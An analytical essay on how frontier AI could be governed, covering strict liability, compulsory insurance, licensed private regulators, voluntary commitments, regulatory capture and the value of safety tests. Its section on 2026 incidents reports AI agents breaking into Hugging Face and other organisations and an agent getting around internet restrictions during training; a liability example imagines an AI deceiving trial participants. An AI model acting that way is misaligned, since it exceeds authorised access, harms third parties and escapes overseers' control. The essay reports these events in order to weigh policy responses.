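CSET describes a similar pressure on real developers. A company may feel pushed to release a model that crosses its own risk threshold because a competitor is likely to release a similar one anyway.

### Stronger tort law

Weil agrees that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe, but he thinks legislators can fix tort law, the law under which people sue for harm. He would start by making developers strictly liable. His *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that American victims generally have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury. This is very hard when even the developer does not fully understand the system, and current law does not count "don't build it" as a reasonable precaution.

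Strict liability would also encourage developers to look for new precautions. Under a negligence rule, they can avoid liability by following established practice, even when it is not good enough. As Shavell notes, they may also do too much of a risky activity because they do not pay for accidents that happen despite reasonable care.

For catastrophes, Weil proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. A court cannot collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer, so it would make the developer pay for the risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1tn. The expected cost is $2bn, so each victim would receive $20m in punitive damages as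 well as the $100,000.

The proposal makes good use of what developers know, because they could choose the cheapest way to make their systems safer. No official would have to write technical rules for models that change every few months. The jury would have better evidence than a regulator, because it would know how an actual system had failed. Weil argues that regulators have to estimate the same risks anyway, and earlier.

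But current American law is a serious obstacle. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in Weil's example they are 200 times the compensation. Weil believes that courts could change the doctrine but that legislation is more likely to succeed. A statute could also set out in advance what developers would owe, which matters because liability changes their behaviour only if they expect it.

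The $2bn award also deters enough only if a smaller accident is almost certain to happen and reach a court. If only one in ten such deployments led to a lawsuit, the developer could expect to pay $0.2bn for a risk that costs society $2bn. When injurers sometimes escape liability, Shavell's remedy is to divide the damages by the chance that they have to pay. That would raise the award to $20bn, which many companies could not pay either.

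Weil acknowledges that his approach works badly if small accidents rarely come before large ones. It could also lead developers to prevent the small accidents that get them sued without reducing the larger danger. Tort law also cannot handle some indirect harms. Suppose one company publishes a model, foreign rivals learn from it, and a third company then rushes out an unsafe system to stay ahead. No court would hold the first company liable for the resulting accident. Weil therefore accepts a role for regulation, but as a supplement to liability.

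### Compulsory insurance

Damages do not deter a developer that believes it will never have to pay them. Weil would therefore also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer would not be allowed to deploy a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up the money instead.

Insurance could solve the problem in the invented example. If the developer had to carry $200bn of cover, the precaution would cut the insurer's expected payments from $2bn a year to $0.4bn. The insurer could offer a discount of up to $1.6bn for the precaution, which costs $1bn, so the developer would take it.

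Insurance can encourage a developer to take precautions only if the insurer can check that it takes them. Shavell shows that insurers who can observe care will charge careful customers less, while those who cannot will usually sell only partial cover, so that customers still have a reason to be careful. An insurer of frontier AI would therefore need access to much of the evidence that developers now keep to themselves. It would also have little past experience from which to judge whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1% or 0.01%.

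Insurers' money is limited too. $200bn is roughly twice what Hurricane Katrina cost them at today's prices. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism in the United States, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share their losses from future attacks. A government that requires insurance against AI catastrophes might also have to share insurers' losses, which would leave taxpayers carrying part of the risk.

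The United States has such an arrangement for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to buy insurance but limits their liability, so the public bears much of the harm above the limit. Weil opposes this model for AI because it would weaken developers' reasons to prevent the worst accidents. But without a limit, insurers may refuse to sell any cover, and requiring developers to have insurance would then amount to a ban. That might be the right result for a sufficiently dangerous model, but it would leave a decision about public safety to insurers.

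### Private regulators

Governments could also create a market in regulation. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes a range of ways to use markets to measure and reduce AI risks, from complete self-governance to government mandates with penalties. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a system towards the mandatory end. Governments would decide what regulation must achieve and license private companies to achieve it. Each AI developer would have to hire one of these private regulators, which could set requirements for the developer, inspect it and fine it. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would itself have to hire a regulator under this system.

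The proposal responds to two problems. Legislators and officials lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules that keep up with AI, and leaving the details to industry lets companies make decisions about public values. Unlike in self-regulation, the government would decide what outcomes regulation must achieve, as Clark and Hadfield explain in an earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve those outcomes, and the prospect of profit would attract engineers and investors whom governments struggle to recruit.

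Hadfield and Clark apply the idea to biological weapons. A government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A panel of experts would license only testers whose methods justify high confidence that hostile users cannot get meaningful help from a model. The panel would keep checking the testers' work and could recommend tougher requirements as it learned more.

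A developer that can choose its regulator may choose the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could go to another agency if they disliked the rating. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments audit the regulators' results and withdraw licences from those that let their customers cheat. They acknowledge that competition between regulators may fail if there are only two or three developers to regulate, which is close to the situation in frontier AI.

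Audits are also much harder when the outcome is rare. A government can count road accidents and penalise a private regulator if the self-driving cars it oversees crash too often, but it cannot wait for pandemics to find out which testing company was too lenient. The panel would have to judge the quality of the tests directly, so the government would still need experts who understand frontier models.

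California has adopted a much weaker version. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a way for the state to recognise auditors with proven expertise in AI risk as "independent verification organizations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria. The auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the fee may not depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending auditors with conflicts of interest.

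California's SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an auditor. Its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary (McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). As late as January 2026, the bill would have created a state commission on AI safety (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026), but the final law leaves the work to an existing agency. Developers may hire auditors mainly because they could be sued, and courts can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The law may therefore make liability work better, but it cannot replace liability.

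### What developers have promised

Developers have also made their own promises, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to CSET's summary, the companies promised to manage risks effectively, hold themselves accountable and be open with outsiders, including governments. They also agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

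The commitments led several developers to publish detailed safety policies, which outsiders can use to judge their conduct. But no one can enforce the commitments, and the companies themselves decide what they mean. According to TIME, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in August 2025 of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of the safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and no independent body had the power to decide who was right.

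Anthropic had gone further than most companies by pledging to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This makes sense for a single company, since a pause might only hand the lead to a less careful competitor. But the promise to pause would then no longer apply when competition is closest, which is when *Racing to the Precipice* predicts the greatest danger.

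### Break-ins and pauses in 2026

These promises faced a harder test in the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

Two weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. That month, an OpenAI agent in training got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of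 top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

The companies did respond. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After the September incident, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

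These pauses are the best evidence for self-regulation. They slowed the companies down in a close race, and a simple reading of the race model would not have predicted them. But most of them came after agents had reached outside systems. The companies also decided what to stop and when to start again, and no outside body could make them wait longer. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run.

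The incidents also support Weil's case. He worried that small accidents might be too rare to give courts a chance to act, but several happened within a few months in 2026. Developers can afford to pay for the damage from break-ins of this size, so liability could work here if the victims sued. But a victim first has to find out whose agent was responsible, and in the Hugging Face case much of that information came from OpenAI's own investigation.

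On 29 September President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor might catch problems that a company's own staff miss or prefer to ignore. But the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

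### Developers' calls for public rules

Some developers now say that voluntary measures are not enough. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that careful companies cannot protect the public from careless ones, so legislation is needed, starting with transparency rules. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. A few days earlier, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters.

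In a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former staff of frontier AI companies argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient. As CSET explains, those protections focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. An employee who reports that a company has broken a voluntary promise may therefore have no legal protection. If the promise became law, reporting a breach would be much safer.

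A company may want regulation for self-interested reasons. Large developers can afford compliance costs that might ruin a smaller rival, and they may hope to influence the rules, which is one route to regulatory capture. But a company can also sincerely want a rule that it would not follow alone. In the race model, every team could be better off if all of them were careful, but each has a reason to cut corners if it expects the others to. A law that binds every team removes that reason.

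Not every developer supports an industry-wide slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that one was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. A voluntary agreement would be fragile, because one large company that stayed out could put pressure on all the others. Even willing companies might need the state's help to slow down together, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. Weil, who wants courts rather than regulators at the centre of AI governance, suggests that governments may need to grant exemptions.

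## How government action can fail or do harm

A government that steps in where markets and courts fall short may do no better, or may make matters worse. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticized his colleagues for comparing real markets with ideal governments, which he called the "nirvana" approach. A fair comparison is between a flawed market and a flawed government. The argument's fourth premise, that governments can reduce the dangers of frontier AI without doing more harm than they prevent, therefore needs its own defence.

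### Four things a government can do

A government can learn about a danger, for example by testing models or requiring developers to report accidents. It can prepare, for example by helping hospitals back up their records or by stockpiling vaccines. It can set rules, such as a minimum standard for safeguards. It can also stop an activity by blocking a release or ordering a developer to shut a model down. A duty to report accidents is legally a rule, but it counts here as learning because its purpose is to inform the government.

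Mistakes do far more harm in some of these functions than in others. A useless test wastes some government money and some engineers' time. But if the government wrongly blocks a model that would have helped to find new drugs, patients suffer for lack of those drugs and may never know it.

### What officials cannot know

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central authority can gather the knowledge an economy depends on. In his example, a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. A planner would have to collect what each manufacturer knows about its own needs and substitutes, and much of that information would be out of date before anyone could act on it.

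The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe similar problems with AI rules in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A law might classify all AI used in hiring as high-risk, although software that rejects applicants matters far more than software that turns scanned CVs into text. A law might also hold developers responsible for uses of a general-purpose model that they cannot foresee.

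But prices only carry information about costs that somebody pays, so a developer cannot learn from them that its model has made a pandemic slightly more likely. Hayek himself accepted in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that prices do not deal with factory smoke or deforestation, and that some other method is needed. Knowledge about frontier models is also much less scattered than knowledge about tin, because a few companies hold most of it. Officials can test whether a model helps a novice recover a virus without knowing every use of the model.

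Hayek's objection is therefore a strong argument against detailed rules about how people may use AI, but a weak one against testing for a few dangerous capabilities. It also supports rules that set a goal and let developers choose the method, since a safeguard that works today may be obsolete in a year.

### Regulation that serves the regulated

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries usually get the regulation they want and that it mainly benefits them. If a rule would bring one company $100m and cost a million customers $100 each, the company will hire lobbyists and the customers probably won't notice. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let any new major airline into the market since 1938.

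*AI Regulation is Unsafe*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that governments might set some reasonable rules on misuse, but predicts many costly ones that protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense. It also argues that no government would seriously consider rules against AI that pursues aims of its own. That claim now looks wrong, because in September 2026 Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

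Frontier AI looks vulnerable to regulatory capture. A few rich companies make up the industry and employ many of the people who understand the technology, some of whom move between industry and government. These companies could press for mandatory audits that only they can afford, or persuade officials to make the companies' own methods the legal standard.

However, capture is partial and can end. Congress opened the airline market in 1978 and later abolished the Board. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that capture is a matter of degree and that an industry can also capture a government to weaken regulation. Because companies can also lobby to be left alone, Stigler's reasoning doesn't generally support leaving an industry alone. For example, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor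 in May 2026 to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Smaller rivals and later benefits

Rules can also protect large companies without any lobbying. A $5m audit takes 0.01% of the revenue of a developer that brings in $50bn, but half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10m. Something similar happened after the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and that new releases fell by half.

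In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, warned that inconsistent rules across American states would burden small businesses most and might drive some services out of the strictest states. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600bn by 2035. But as Broadband Breakfast reports, about $561bn of that is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

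A law can exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, covers only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. In a November essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei also proposed aiming compulsory audits mainly at the developers of the most advanced systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). Since training a frontier model is already very expensive, an audit would add little to the cost of entering the market. But a threshold based on computing power will miss a growing number of dangerous models as training becomes more efficient.

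Safety rules can do harm by delaying useful products, and such delay is hard to avoid. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that new medicines work, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year had fallen by more than half, and concluded that the law did more harm than good. Critics replied that the fall had begun before 1962. Bad drugs and late drugs both have real victims, but the people harmed by delay are much harder to identify.

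As an invented example, suppose a new model would bring benefits of $100bn a year and a safety test would delay it by two weeks. The delay would cost about $4bn, which is worth paying if the test removes a 1% chance of a $400bn disaster, but not if it removes a 0.1% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can put a meaningful probability on such a disaster, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. If they are right, governments can use this kind of arithmetic to see what the disagreement is about, but not to settle it.

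### Rivalry with China

The Trump administration's main argument against strict rules is that America would lose its lead. On 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, President Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details, and he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

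The policy behind these remarks dates mostly from March, when the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. David Sacks, its AI adviser, said that 50 different sets of state rules would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race" (Associated Press, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026). The plan would bar states from regulating AI development at all, on the grounds that AI development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security (National Law Review, *The Politics of AI Regulation*, 2026). It also opposes a new federal AI regulator and relies on existing agencies and industry standards (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026).

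Trump restated his position at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government would not let anyone "stifle" it. Reports differ on what he rejected. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", while The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation". Opposing all robust regulation would exclude strict American rules, while opposing "globalist regulation" would exclude only international ones.

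If advanced AI brings military power, a country that stops developing it while its rival continues may lose the ability to defend itself and any say over how others use the technology. American voters cannot make China pause, so a long pause by the United States alone would be risky, and the administration has good reason to oppose one.

The effect of a shorter delay depends on whether it holds up research or only the release of a model. If a two-week test delays only the release, the company's researchers can start on the next model in the meantime, and the country's lead in research barely changes. If research has to wait too, a company that trains four models a year loses eight weeks every year. A six-month lead would then be gone in a little over three years, assuming the rival lost no time.

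A lead also doesn't protect a country from its own accidents. An American AI agent that escapes its developer's control can attack American hospitals, however far behind China is. A government that treats a rival's success as a disaster has more reason to let its companies cut corners, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. And testing can help protect a lead, for instance by showing whether foreign spies could steal an AI model.

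The administration does restrict companies when it believes this will preserve America's advantage. Days before the Shenzhen speech, it issued a rule that would require data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get an American licence before exporting advanced American chips to customers in those countries. The aim is to stop China from using such chips through data centres abroad, as Business Standard reports. Yet by May 2026 the administration had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped such shipments. If the chips had arrived, they might have done more to close the gap between China and America than a few weeks of testing would.

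### What Congress may do

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026, as Keith notes. The administration has tried to override state laws through an executive order, its March framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws.

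The FRONTIER Act includes three of the four functions. Developers would have to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the bill, is rewriting it so that it would leave stricter state laws in force and require developers to disclose work on recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

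Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass. He may hesitate. In a September poll cited by IBTimes UK, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 67% disapproved of his handling of AI.

### An overbearing state or a powerless one

A government strong enough to control AI developers might also become a danger to its own people. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) builds on the argument of *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, that people are free only while the state and society are strong enough to check each other. A state that is too weak cannot keep order or protect rights, and one that is too strong crushes opposition. The corridor between these extremes is narrow because the state and society both keep trying to gain power, and a new technology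 can suddenly favour one of them.

Bullock and colleagues focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats the top tenth of skilled adults at a wide range of mental work. AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction.

AGI makes an overbearing state more likely because it reduces the staff needed for surveillance. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people. With AGI, a government could analyse every camera feed and bank transfer with very few staff, and could punish offences that police now overlook. The paper's example of such an offence is rolling slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, which Tesla's driving software learned from human drivers. Police usually let people do this, but regulators had Tesla recall the software in 2022. Human officials can also refuse an abusive order,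 and nobody knows whether AI systems that replaced them would.

The state is more likely to become powerless if AGI spreads widely. Criminals could use it to invent false identities or move money through arrangements too complicated for investigators to follow. Billions of AI agents acting for their users could produce more activity than any government agency could oversee. If private groups with AGI provided better services than the government, people might stop seeing a reason to obey it.

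The paper supports these claims with history and reasoning, since no country has AGI, and it does not estimate how likely either outcome is. It deals mainly with how governments would use AI themselves, a separate question from whether they should regulate developers. For example, a government could ban its police from using AI surveillance and still require safety tests.

But power over developers can also help a government misuse AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a worrying example of state control the American government's decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which arose from a dispute over limits on the military's use of AI. In an interview with Persuasion, the policy analyst Dean Ball discussed why domestic surveillance was one of the main points of disagreement.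 The law generally stops the government from collecting Americans' private data directly without a warrant, but agencies can buy data that companies have collected, and AI could sift through far more of it than human analysts could.

A minister who can block the release of any AI model could threaten a company that refuses to help with surveillance or builds a chatbot that criticises the government. Legislators can reduce this danger by limiting the power to specific risks, requiring officials to publish their reasons, letting courts review each order quickly and making orders expire unless officials renew them. Doing nothing has political risks too, because a government that fails to prevent a disaster may take sweeping emergency powers afterwards.

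### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer an alternative to controlling who can develop powerful AI. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations take years to adapt to a new technology. They consider a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals to be speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They argue that a system has to prove reliable on less important decisions before a company trusts it with important ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because somebody asked it to fetch some quickly would never be trusted with important decisions.

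They therefore want governments to concentrate on resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning freely downloadable models. The knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. Nonproliferation would also leave more people relying on the same few models. Attackers could then exploit a flaw in one model everywhere it was used, as computer worms exploited flaws in Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

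In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan judge government action by whether it restricts people before any harm has been shown, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification must be. They regard voluntary testing before release as fairly mild and licences for every new model as extreme.

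Under this view, governments would still have a lot to do. Officials would fund research on risks, hire technical experts, build early-warning systems, require transparency and accident reports from developers, and protect whistleblowers and independent researchers. To guard against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. Its proponents also favour more competition and open models, although they admit that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

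Events in 2026 exposed a gap in the argument about gradual trust. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so customers had not had a chance to reject them. The pauses that followed fit the argument but came too late to prevent the break-in. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the original essay, adds that a technology can spread gradually at first and still turn out to be unlike earlier ones.

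Resilience also takes time and competent government. Many hospitals cannot repair their software in the few months before a dangerous capability becomes freely available. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that restricting access may help in the short run, and that the American government is bad at the coordination that resilience requires. Governments can combine approaches. Lawfare points out that American aviation authorities approve new aircraft and also regulate pilots and maintenance.

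Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions partly on moral grounds. They hold that a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But a developer that releases a risky model is also acting on a controversial belief, and strangers may be harmed if that belief is wrong. The principle is a good reason to demand evidence before stopping an activity, but it doesn't show that the developer should have the final say.

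People who expect much faster change also want governments to learn about AI and prepare for it, though they disagree on most other things with people who expect slower change. *Radical Optionality*, for example, starts from a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years as deeply as the industrial revolution did, and it recommends building the capacity to govern AI.

### When gathering knowledge does harm

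Even learning about AI risks can be dangerous, depending on what data a government collects. To find out who is asking about pathogens, officials might demand users' conversations with a chatbot, which can include medical worries and political opinions. A state institute can test the model without these conversations, by asking it questions about pathogens and checking its responses.

Governments can also fail to protect the information they collect. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. A state institute's notes on how to get past a model's safeguards would help criminals, and details of training methods would help rival companies and China. The institute can limit the damage by testing models on the developer's computers and not keeping copies.

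An institute that can test models only with the developer's permission may also soften its criticism to keep that permission. This is a form of capture, even if the developer pays the institute nothing. A legal right of access would make the institute less dependent on developers, though it would give the state more power.

The table sets each objection against the four functions.

| Objection | Learning | Preparing | Setting rules | Stopping an activity |
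|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials lack knowledge | Weak, since learning is the remedy | Moderate, as hospitals know their own weaknesses best | Strong against detailed rules on use | Strong if the evidence of danger is poor |
| Industry captures the regulator | Moderate if testers depend on developers for access | Weak, apart from wasteful contracts | Strong | Strong if large companies can get rivals blocked |
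| Rules entrench large firms and delay benefits | Weak if only the largest developers must report | Very weak | Moderate, depending on thresholds and delays | Strong |
| Restraint helps China | Weak unless secrets leak | Very weak | Moderate if research has to wait | Strong if America stops alone |
| The state gains too much power | Strong if officials collect users' data, weak if they only test models | Weak, apart from emergency powers | Moderate | Strong without limits and court review |
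| AI is a normal technology | None, as this view asks for more learning | None, as this view puts preparation first | Weak against transparency, strong against licensing | Strong |

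## Acting before the evidence is complete

Learning about AI risks attracts the weakest objections of the four things a government can do about them. But learning takes time, and companies keep releasing new models while officials study those already out. A government therefore has to decide how much to do before it knows how dangerous the models are.

### Two dilemmas

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time the harm is obvious, control has become slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. When smog and congestion became obvious, cities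 had already grown up around the car.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that a technology becomes harder to control because people and institutions adjust their behaviour to it, and those who benefit from it then resist changes. A widely used AI model can become harder to control in a similar way. Bengio and colleagues point out that a few models underpin services in health, finance and education, and that fixing a model after release disrupts whatever depends on it.

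Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma". The best models improve from month to month, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and major laws take years to pass. Policymakers who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed, but if they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, and a threshold based on training doesn't count that computation.

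Collingridge worried that if society waited, it would become too dependent on a technology to change it. The evidence dilemma would remain even if a model were always easy to withdraw, because people could get hurt while researchers were still gathering evidence. There is solid evidence about harm from AI-generated media. The dilemma is worse for risks from future capabilities, where the evidence comes mostly from laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

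*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) argues that people who cite Collingridge's dilemma often overlook his own answers to it. He recommended making decisions that are easy to correct and keeping several technical options available instead of relying on one. He preferred many small units to a few large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its handful of developers and enormous data centres, is close to what he advised against.

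### The precautionary principle

Unlike either dilemma, the precautionary principle is a guide to what a government should do, but its versions differ widely in what they call for. In the weak form, found in the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development (1992), a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This rules out one excuse for doing nothing, but it doesn't require a government to act, and it leaves room to weigh costs.

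The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something risky. In its most extreme version, the government forbids any activity that might endanger the public until proponents show that the activity is safe. *Radical Optionality*, an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, rejects this version because regulation can do more harm than the risk it addresses. They argue that strict rules on nuclear power kept countries burning fossil fuels, and that the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. The European Union uses a milder version, which considers the drawbacks of regulating as well as those of failing to regulate, and its code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to that version.

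Some scholars defend strong precaution only for catastrophes. If human extinction is an infinite loss, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept the logic but doubt that it settles anything about AI, because AI might also prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. If precaution and its alternative both carry a small chance of an infinite loss, the argument favours neither. A government still needs evidence about which course makes catastrophe less likely.

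### What a test is worth

Decision theorists value information by how much it improves a decision. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. If it is dangerous and the government does nothing, society loses $100 billion. Restricting the model prevents that loss, but costs $12 billion whether or not the model is dangerous.

Waiting costs 10 on average (10% of 100) and restricting costs 12, so a government with no further information should wait. If it could find out for certain whether each model was dangerous, it would restrict only the dangerous ones, at an average cost of 1.2 (10% of 12). Perfect information is therefore worth 8.8 (10 minus 1.2).

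Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, the test flags 80 of them, along with 90 of the 900 safe ones. The government restricts those 170 models at a cost of 12 each, and the 20 dangerous models the test misses cause disasters that cost 100 each. The total is 4,040, or about 4 per model. Without the test, the government's best option is to allow every model, which costs 10 per model. The test therefore saves about 6 per model, and the government should run it if it costs less than that.

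| What the government does | Average cost per model |
|---|---|
| Restricts every model | 12 |
| Waits | 10 |
| Tests, but gets the result after half the harm has happened | 8.04 |
| Tests in time and restricts the flagged models | 4.04 |
| Restricts only the dangerous models, with perfect information | 1.2 |

A flagged model has only a 47% chance of being dangerous. Restricting it still makes sense, because the expected loss from leaving it unrestricted is 47 and restriction costs 12. At these costs, any chance of danger above 12% justifies restriction. A government that acted only when danger was more likely than not would ignore every flag, and its average cost would return to 10. A government that followed the strong precautionary principle would restrict too much. Even a model that passes the test has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, so no developer could prove its model safe, and the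 government would restrict every model at a cost of 12 each.

The test is useless if no result could change the government's decision. If it flagged 75% of safe models, for example, a flag would raise the estimated chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 10.6%, and the government would wait whatever the result.

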